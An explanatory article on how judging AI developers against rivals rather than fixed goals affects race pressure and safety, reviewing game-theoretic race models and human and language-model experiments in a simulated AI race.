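# Judging AI developers against rivals or against fixed goals, and the effect on the race

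## What does it mean to judge an AI developer against its rivals or against a fixed goal?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the best capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and they release models often. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), from the Hindi-language daily Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models from the four companies between January and 18 November 2026, with OpenAI releasing the most (14) and Meta the fewest (7). TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a new flagship within ten days that November. A developer can therefore nearly always compare itself with a rival's recent result. It can also ignore that result and ask whether it has reached a goal of its own.

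People compare AI developers mostly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as programming problems with automatic tests of the answers. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by users' votes. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and risks. It may also have a safety framework, which is its published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. These rules are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, in cyberattacks for example, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards.

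Researchers care whether AI developers are judged against rivals or a fixed goal because of race pressure, the incentive to move faster or accept more risk because a rival may get ahead. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call it an amplifier because it makes every other AI risk worse by pushing companies to deploy before they have tested enough. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several anonymous rounds. "Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. The experts put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, by late 2030 at 16.6% if nobody adds new precautions. These figures are only averaged opinions. Encouragingly, competitive dynamics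 is not among the five risks that the experts still put above 10% if companies and governments take pragmatic precautions. But the survey's definition covers any rush for "strategic or economic advantage", whatever its source, and the right remedy depends a good deal on the source.

### Relative and absolute goals

A relative goal, such as leading a leaderboard or launching first, depends on how rivals perform. An absolute goal, or fixed goal, is one that a developer can meet or miss whatever rivals do. Beating one's own previous model counts as absolute. For example, Anthropic says that its Claude Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, a comparison that doesn't depend on any other company's models.

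OpenAI has judged its models' capability by both kinds of standard. It launched o3 with the claim that the model set a new state of the art on several benchmarks, including Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. That standard is relative, because the claim stops being true once another model scores higher, even if o3 hasn't changed. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI wanted by September 2026 is a fixed goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that it reached this goal by its own measurements, and whether or when Google reached it has no bearing on that result.

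A release date can be relative, set in response to a rival, or absolute, set by the company's own schedule. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman responded to the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model by welcoming the competition and writing, "We will pull up some releases," in a post reproduced in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 may have had first an absolute date and then a relative one. Sun (2025) relays a report in The Verge, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had planned the model for later in December 2025 and brought it forward to the 9th to answer Google's Gemini 3. An OpenAI executive quoted by Fortune (2025) denied that the rivalry had set the date and said the model had been in the works for many months.

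The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Grey and Segerie reproduce its summer 2025 grades for how well seven companies had prepared for extreme risks from future systems. Anthropic came first with a D. A company whose goal was to rank first would have met it with that grade, while one whose goal was a B would still have had most of the work to do. Capability thresholds are also absolute, since they depend on what a model can do. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, as its safety framework defines them, so it restricted Astra to more secure research environments.

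Product quality can also be judged either way. On 1 December 2025, two weeks after the Gemini 3 launch, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025), his memo told staff to improve ChatGPT's response speed, reliability and personalization. Engineers can measure response times and outages without comparing ChatGPT to a Google product. But OpenAI also had a relative aim for ChatGPT that month. According to Sun, it hurried the GPT-5.2 release to close the performance gap with Gemini 3.

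### One year's work under different goals

Suppose a developer's model rises 10 points in a year, from 60 to 70 on a 100-point benchmark, while its rival's model rises 15 points, from 58 to 73.

| The developer's goal | Verdict on the year | What the staff do next |
|---|---|---|
| Score higher than the rival | Failure: a 2-point lead has become a 3-point deficit | Close the gap by the fastest route, and watch for the rival's next release |
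| Reach 70 | Success | Pick a new target, or move people to other work |
| Reach 80 by the end of the year | Failure, 10 points short | Speed up, or move the date |
| Put stronger safeguards on any model that scores 70 or more | The model has crossed the threshold | Build and test the safeguards before release |

The rival's 15-point gain matters only in the top row. Had the rival gained 5 points instead, the developer would have ended the year 7 points ahead and counted the year a success, even though its model and the risks were the same. It could also have succeeded by gaining one point if the rival had not improved. And the goal of being ahead is never permanently met, because each new release by the rival could change who is ahead.

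The relative goal has some merit, though. A rival's gain of 15 is decent evidence that a gain of 15 was possible, and a developer that is satisfied with reaching 70 may have set its target too low. *Competitor Orientation* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1996), a study of ordinary firms, describes the same worry among managers that, because nobody knows what a company's maximum profit would be, a manager who looks only at the company's own profits may settle for mediocre ones.

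### Three uses of a comparison

A developer can put the rival's 73 points to three quite different uses.

A developer can treat its rivals' results as information about how good its own model is and what others have shown to be possible. Anthropic's own results table for Fable 5.2, as reported by TecAdmin, shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%. A customer can use that to choose a model, and an engineer can use it to find a weakness, without either concluding that Anthropic must be first. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. His stated purpose, in the post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, was to inform shared safety standards.

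The developer can also make the comparison its objective, such as "we must get to 74", or a condition in a rule, such as "we will relax this safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without it". Some safety frameworks contain clauses that depend on what rivals do.

These uses can have different effects. Information might even slow a developer down, if it learns that it is comfortably ahead and has time for another month of testing. An objective of leading influences the staff all year round. A condition has no effect until the rival acts, and then it changes what the developer permits itself to do, perhaps with a model that was never behind. Armstrong and Collopy thought it reasonable for managers to study competitors for ideas about design, price and service, but they predicted harm from making the competitor's performance the aim.

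Information tends to become an objective without anyone deciding that it should. Armstrong and Collopy cite a 1983 study by Boynton, Blake and Uhl in which publishing average food prices at stores in four American cities had little effect on shoppers' behavior. The stores, however, responded to one another, and average prices fell by about 2%. Lower food prices are not a bad outcome, and this was a quasi-experiment in a very different trade. But AI leaderboards could plausibly work the same way, with customers largely ignoring a published comparison that the companies themselves act on.

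### Mixed goals, and fixed goals that hurry

Many goals are part relative and part absolute. *Competitor-oriented Objectives* (Armstrong and Green, 2006) describes how Armstrong and Collopy classified the pricing goals of 20 large American companies, using interviews from the 1940s and 1950s. Six companies aimed only at market share, which is relative because it depends on rivals' sales. Five aimed only at profit or stability. The other nine combined profit with market share.

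OpenAI's code red also mixed the two standards. The memo's aims were fixed, but a rival's launch prompted the code red and made it urgent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) uses both standards in one sentence, describing a leap over "all our previous models" and "state-of-the-art performance". Altman's post about DeepSeek mixes them as well. Right after promising to pull releases forward, he wrote that OpenAI was mostly excited to keep executing on its own research roadmap, as quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*. A practical way to separate the two standards in such a goal is to ask what would change if the rival's result changed. If Gemini 3 had flopped, OpenAI would still have wanted a reliable ChatGPT, but it probably would not have postponed other products to get one that month.

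An absolute goal is one that a developer sets without reference to its rivals, and it can still be reckless. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 isn't defined relative to any rival, but a deadline for automating AI research hurries the work just as a competitor would. A fixed safety bar can also be so low that every model clears it.

### Pressure from the market and pressure from the metric

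Some race pressure comes from the market. Customers can switch to the better model, investors can move their money, and staff can leave for the company that seems to be winning. A developer can add to this pressure through the goals it chooses, for instance by tying bonuses to first place or telling a team to launch before a named competitor. If it changes its internal metrics, it can remove the pressure it added but not the pressure from the market.

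The cleanest evidence that some competitive pressure is self-imposed comes from a classroom experiment that Armstrong and Collopy ran, mostly on MBA students with work experience. Each subject played a marketing manager and chose between two prices for a new product, one that would earn the firm $80 million over five years and one that would earn it $40 million. When subjects saw only those figures, 14% chose the smaller profit. A second group was also told that a competitor would lose $100 million if they chose the smaller profit and earn $40 million if they chose the larger one. In that group, 34% chose the smaller profit. A third group was told that the larger profit would leave them behind the competitor, $80 million to $160 million, while the smaller one would put them ahead, $40 million to $20 million. In that group, 60% chose the smaller profit.

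The subject's own profits were identical in all three groups, so the market described in the exercise rewarded the same choice every time. Reviewers objected that subjects might be thinking of the long run, when a weakened competitor would leave the market. Armstrong and Collopy therefore described the choice as already made and asked which of two managers deserved promotion. Between 25% and 52% of subjects, depending on the version, still picked the one who had earned less. However, these past-tense versions had no comparison group without a competitor, and the money was imaginary throughout the experiment. The experiment is good evidence that people can put competitive pressure on themselves in response to a figure about a competitor, but it doesn't measure how much this happens inside an AI company.

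OpenAI's code red shows how hard it is to separate market pressure from management choice in practice. The market pressure was real. PPC Land reports that Google's new model, Gemini 3, had passed OpenAI's on industry benchmark tests and sent Google's stock soaring. OpenAI responded by delaying its plans for advertising, a source of revenue, to concentrate on ChatGPT. Yet the launch affected ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had used code reds before to focus staff on a single goal, so some of the urgency was a management choice. But Altman could not have known in advance how little damage Gemini 3 would do, and the code red may itself have limited the damage.

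Self-imposed pressure and market pressure also reinforce each other. If one developer decides that it must always lead, it will ship sooner, and its rivals will then lose customers to a better product. A developer that gives up the goal of leading may therefore feel less relief than it hoped for if its competitors keep that goal.

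## Why would a goal of being ahead lead a developer to accept more risk?

Comparing itself with rivals can help a developer, for a reason economists first identified when studying employees' pay. An employer can often see what people produce but not how hard they work. Output depends on effort, on luck that affects the whole trade, and on luck that affects one worker alone, so an employer who looks at a single worker can't tell whether a bad year came from low effort or bad luck. If everyone else had a bad year too, the cause was probably shared, and the employer can allow for it. Economists call this relative performance evaluation, and Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981) explains what it is useful for.

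The same reasoning applies to AI developers, because faster chips or a newly published training method will raise every developer's scores in the same year. In the earlier example, a developer's model gained 10 points while its rival's gained 15. If shared luck added 12 points to every developer's score, that developer had a poor year, which it could not have learned from its own result. One rival's score also reflects that rival's own luck, so the average of several rivals is a better guide. In the standard version of Holmström's model, the best pay scheme depends only on a worker's own output and the group's average output, so the employer does not need to know how the workers rank.

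Holmström concluded that "competition per se is worthless" and that its only merit is the information it yields. His theory therefore supports looking at a rival's results, but it gives a developer no reason to make being ahead the goal.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes his move from models of pay for performance alone to models in which employees have many tasks. A strong reward for the part of a job that is easy to measure tends to pull effort away from the rest. A benchmark score is easy to measure, unlike the number of undiscovered faults.

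### Tournaments, and why the one behind gambles

In 1981, Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen studied pay that depends only on rank. In their two-worker tournament, the employer fixes a large prize for the winner and a smaller one for the loser, whatever the margin of victory. Each worker adds effort until the burden of a little more would equal the expected gain, which is the difference between the prizes multiplied by the extra chance of winning. Effort therefore rises with the difference between the prizes and falls when luck matters more, because a little extra effort is then less likely to decide the result. Lazear and Rosen showed that, if workers don't mind risk, the right prizes can draw out as much effort as paying by the piece. Tournaments also have the advantage that rank is often easier to observe than exact output.

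Contestants in that basic model choose only how hard to work. If they can also choose how much risk to take, the one behind may have reason to gamble. Suppose the developer on 70 points has one training run left before a large customer chooses between it and the rival on 73. A careful run would add 2 points for certain. A hurried run would have a 40% chance of adding 5 points and would otherwise lose 10. On average the hurried run loses 4 points, but it gives the developer a 40% chance of winning the customer, while the careful run gives it none. The developer loses the customer whether it finishes on 60 points or 72, so a failed gamble leaves it no worse off than a careful run would. The rival has reason to avoid risk, at least while its lead is comfortable, because a gamble could only lose it the customer.

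A fixed goal of 75 points would tempt the developer into the same gamble, because a near miss would also earn nothing. The temptation therefore comes from all-or-nothing rewards rather than from comparison itself. But a developer can choose a fixed goal that careful work will reach, while a rival's score is outside its control.

### Racing to the precipice

The developer in this example risks only its own score, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which a team risks everybody's safety.

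1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. A unit of caution therefore costs a unit of speed.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions have no effect.
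5. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that sees another succeed gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward the others.

The maximum µ represents how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. If µ is large, the teams are usually so far apart in skill that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. If µ is close to zero, the winner depends almost entirely on how much each team skimps.

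A goal of being ahead enters the model through a team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success no better than a disaster, roughly as a developer would if its only goal were to be first. A real developer's enmity would come partly from the revenue it could lose and partly from the goals it sets itself.

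Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. This is easiest to find when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But its AI also becomes more dangerous by the same small amount, which matters only if the team wins, with probability 1/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the equilibrium is total safety.

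With two teams, a µ of 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Halving the enmity raises safety to 1 and removes the danger. Real races are surely more complicated, but this shows why the goals developers choose could matter even if the technology and the number of competitors stay the same.

### Does it help to know where the rival stands?

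In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows every team's capability, only the two strongest teams affect the outcome. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and has chosen a safety level of 0.5, and enmity is 1, so that a team gets nothing if its rival succeeds. The pursuer can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It will do so, because that gives it almost a 20% chance of a working AI. The leader must then cut its safety too, and it is secure only once its safety has fallen to 0.3, where the pursuer could not overtake even with no precautions. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead is very dangerous however capable the leader is.

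When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak teams take risks. A risky winner then requires every team to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
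| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be weak. The risk can also be lower when teams know each other's capability. With two teams and both µ and enmity at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know each other's.

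Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but the argument about the leader depends only on the pursuer's enmity. A leader that stopped caring about being first would still want to win, because the pursuer's AI would be less safe than its own. To stay ahead of a pursuer that cared a great deal about being first, it would still have to limit its own safety. So in this model, the leader would face the same pressure to limit safety if it alone dropped the goal of being ahead.

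Whether public leaderboards are dangerous depends on how much a small lead is worth. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead modelled a race between two states in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. They call a race decisive if a small lead greatly improves those odds. Rivals who learn each other's position may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. Other races are safer when the two sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

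People may also hurry because they don't know how close a rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the United States pressed ahead with the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got, and that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

The commercial race in frontier AI doesn't look very decisive, since several developers release flagship models within days of one another and customers can switch. But a developer might believe that the first company to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead, and so see itself in a highly decisive race. The same leaderboard could plausibly ease competition for current customers while intensifying the race to automate AI research.

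Emery-Xu and colleagues also allowed the loser's precautions to affect the risk, which seems closer to an industry where the second-placed company releases its model too. The more those precautions matter, the more dangerous the modelled race becomes, because each developer slows itself down by being cautious while everyone shares the benefit.

### Why the danger itself may not stop the race

All the teams in these models would suffer from a disaster, and fear of one slows them down, but often not by enough. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. It assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that an unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for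 everyone. If the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

They also found a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, yet the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained in a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy that a firm that stays out suffers from the catastrophe just the same, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The critical number also matters for policy, because giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below it.

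*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a more extreme result. In its model, the expected loss from catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player decides when to deploy, and making the catastrophe bigger deters nobody. This seems too strong for a race with only a few developers, where one company's haste could noticeably raise the total risk. By contrast, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. Under some payoffs, pausing is the only equilibrium.

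How much risk a developer accepts therefore depends largely on how it weighs its own contribution to the danger. A developer that thinks "someone else will do it anyway" will assume the danger exists whatever it does. It will act differently if it believes its own next release could be the one that goes wrong.

### Rushing, and waiting for a rival to go first

Rivals can also slow a firm down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms over two periods, where each firm's AI may turn out to be unsafe. A firm that releases in the first period gets a larger share of the market, and everyone learns whether its product is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. A firm that holds back runs a beta test, a trial before general release, which gives an imperfect indication of safety. The two firms' risks are correlated because AI developers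 build their systems in similar ways.

Choi and colleagues compared what the firms do with what would maximize their joint profit. When the chance of an unsafe product is fairly low, both firms may release too early because each fears losing the larger market share. At a higher chance, they may release too late. Joint profit would be highest if both released and learned from the experience, but each would rather let the other find out whether the product is safe. At a still higher chance, neither releases, which also maximizes joint profit.

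Developers are more likely to rush when their products are similar, even though similarity also lets them learn more from a rival's experience. This is because a head start is worth having only if both products turn out to be safe; if the rival's product fails, there is no competitor to get ahead of. The more alike the products are, the more likely it is that both are safe.

In some cases the model has two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both rush. Choi and colleagues call the second a race driven by fear of missing out. Each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait, so an expectation about the rival can start the rush even if the technology and the customers stay the same. This part of the model most resembles the situation of a developer watching a competitor's rumored launch date.

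These results assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, which limits where they apply. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded or undo a catastrophe. In those cases, learning from the first release would be a very bad plan.

### How much of the haste comes from the contest?

Developers could move too fast even if nobody cared about being first, because each one gets the benefits of its own speed while the danger falls on all of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate this effect from the contest for first place. In its model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research, during the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves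 a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

At full speed, the three labs in Gan's model devote 50% of their computing power to capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. These figures are assumptions, and the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a common rule instead held every lab to the share that was best for the three together, they would devote 0.06%, finish in 69 months and run a risk of about 6%.

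Gan explains the difference by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab would accept it. Three labs acting together would accept the delay if it cut the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by at least 0.25%, which is the cost of waiting a month for their money. A lab in the race would require a cut of 8.3%. Of this, 0.25% is the same cost of waiting, 0.5% arises because the lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the other 7.5% comes from the contest between the labs.

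That 7.5% rests on an assumption, not a measurement. Gan assumed that racing labs choose a 50% share, then picked the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The share of the excess risk that the contest accounts for also depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the risk under the common rule. If he first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%, or 44% when Gan starts from a 25% risk of catastrophe. The contest perhaps accounts for around half of the excess risk in this model, but the share could be much higher or lower.

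Gan's contest is also for money, so the incentive to win comes from the market rather than from the labs' internal metrics. But a lab that wants to be first for its own sake acts as though the prize were larger than it is. In the model, reducing the prize to a third of its size cuts the research share from 50% to about 8% and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If two thirds of the prize existed only in the labs' own goals, they could get the same reduction if all three changed those goals. Nobody knows what the true fraction is.

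Gan differs from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on what happens when one lab holds back. According to the Harris School article, if a firm credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small step back by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. When one of the three labs goes down to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as a common rule would achieve. One lab's restraint therefore helps somewhat, but most of the benefit comes only if the others are bound too. In another 2026 model, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms keep adjusting their pace, and a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

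### Weeks of testing: an invented example

These models cover whole technologies, while a developer's managers face the smaller decision of how long to test a finished AI model before releasing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the expected loss from undiscovered faults after *t* weeks of testing is 40e^(−t/4) million dollars. The loss starts at $40 million and falls by about 22% a week. Suppose also that each week of delay costs $2 million.

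The developer should keep testing as long as another week saves more than it costs. The weekly saving at week *t* is 10e^(−t/4), which falls to the weekly cost of 2 after 6.4 weeks. Suppose that fear of being overtaken adds 3 to that cost, 2 from the market and 1 from the company's internal metrics, such as a bonus for launching first.

| Situation | Cost of a week's delay | Best length of testing | Expected loss that remains |
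|---|---|---|---|
| No fear of being overtaken | 2 | 6.4 weeks | 8 |
| Fear from the market and from internal metrics | 5 | 2.8 weeks | 20 |
| Fear from the market only | 4 | 3.7 weeks | 16 |

Fear of being overtaken shortens the developer's testing by 3.7 weeks. The bonus accounts for one of the three units of added pressure and the market for the other two, but scrapping the bonus restores only 0.9 weeks, about a quarter of the lost time. Each unit of pressure removed restores more time than the one before. If the market's two units also disappeared one at a time, the last would restore 1.6 weeks.

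The example assumes that the developer bears the full loss from every fault. In practice users and bystanders would bear some of it, as they do in the model by Choi and colleagues. If the developer bears only half, it tests for 3.7 weeks when it has no fear of rivals. Under the full pressure of 5 a week, it releases the model untested. Removing the bonus leads it to test for 0.9 weeks, which lowers the expected loss to everyone from 40 to 32, still four times the 8 in the table's top row.

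The calculation also treats the rival's behavior as fixed. A real competitor might respond to a later release by relaxing or by hurrying, and its own launch might reveal faults that both models share. The pressure would presumably jump when a launch looks close, rather than stay at 3 every week. Some faults could do harm that can't be measured in money. The calculation also assumes that the developer calmly works out the best date and keeps to it, whereas many of the students in Armstrong and Collopy's experiment gave up half of their own firm's profit once they saw a competitor's figures.

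## How do people behave when they can see that they are behind?

Armstrong and Collopy's students each made a single choice, while competitors in a race make many and can react to each other every time. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them at random. Each player ran an imaginary company racing another for "technological supremacy", under these rules:

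1. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5.
2. Each round also pays a little. Players get 1 unit each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. It then has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, which makes nine rounds on average.
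4. The company that has gone furthest wins 100 units, worth £2. Tied companies split the prize.
5. A winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players face the same risk, but a player who finishes behind faces none.

After each round the players saw both companies' moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk, so everyone always knew who was ahead.

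A player with even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, which makes this a highly decisive race in Emery-Xu and colleagues' sense. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 units. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe move in nine rounds carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so that player can expect about 99 units.

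### What predicted unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Instead, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gambles did not predict Unsafe play.

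The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for how each race unfolded. The added group also differed in where its members came from. In the regression sample, 69% were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the group with a 60% maximum and 43% in the group with a 90% maximum.

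The remaining findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. They come from regressions on 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward.

The firmest finding is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds were about 1.8 times higher (a coefficient of 0.607), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The association appears in every main regression that includes the rival's last move, but it is weaker in the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which gives each pair of players its own baseline. There the odds are only 1.3 times higher, with a p-value of 0.057. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)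 The association might also overstate how much people react to each other. A player who keeps choosing Unsafe may provoke the rival into doing the same, and the rival's moves will then predict the player's next move without having caused it. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these figures as causal.

The evidence about being behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. In the regression that includes each player's first-round choice, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, with a p-value of 0.048. Without the first-round choice, the p-value is 0.113. Both figures apply only when the two players had just chosen Safe. Adding up the coefficients from the first of these regressions gives the pattern in other situations:

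| What happened in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | −26% |
| The player chose Safe, the rival Unsafe | −7% |
| The player chose Unsafe, the rival Safe | +19% |
| Both players chose Unsafe | +23% |

Players who had just played safely chose Unsafe more often when they fell behind, while those who had just taken a risk chose it less often. In the regressions that estimate one average effect for all four situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The title therefore overstates what the regressions show.

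But falling behind could still have a real effect. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders will tend to be people who like choosing it, and this would mask some of the effect. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

Earlier experiments make it more plausible that people gamble when they are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han summarize six studies of tournaments, among them Nieken and Sliwka's *Risk-taking tournaments* (2010) and *Competition and risk-taking* (2023) by Gürtler, Struth and Thon. They report that people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes more of the reward, and that the response varies with people's standing, their sex and whether they have won before. Taking more risk when unlikely to win fits the theory of tournaments, in which a player who is behind has little to lose. But we can't tell from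 these findings how large the effect would be in a race where risk builds up over many decisions.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model to explain their results. Simulated players tend to imitate whoever earns more, and each uses one of four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start with Unsafe and then copy. When imitation is strong, the model predicts that always Unsafe will dominate at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier that starts with Unsafe at 60%, and the copier that starts with Safe at 90%. A later reconstruction puts the predicted share of Unsafe moves at these three risk levels at 99%, 98% and 2%. Real people chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time, and the model comes close to those figures only when imitation is weak and players often switch strategies at random. The model shows that copying could keep unsafe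 development going, but the researchers chose the strategies after seeing the data, so the fit is not independent evidence that people behaved this way.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race and compared them with 340 of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

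People and models differ more in their sequences of moves than in their averages. Pham and colleagues sorted these sequences into 11 common patterns and found all 11 among the people. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of the patterns, and 95% of those by GPT-5-nano fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano nearly matched the human average, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns. Models therefore make poor substitutes for people in this experiment, even when their averages agree.

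Pham and colleagues also reran the original regression on the human data and got almost identical coefficients, which confirms the original calculation but not its interpretation. They then tested which facts about the game best predicted each player's next move. For people, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight and the gap between the companies for only 14%, less than the round number. These predictions were only slightly better than chance, but they too suggest that people paid more attention to the rival's last move than to the gap.

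Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played in races of three, four and five companies. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. GPT-5-nano took more risks when behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% when leading or tied for the lead. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because choosing Unsafe is what puts a company in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

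The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The researchers call all their findings exploratory.

### Does seeing the rival's result matter?

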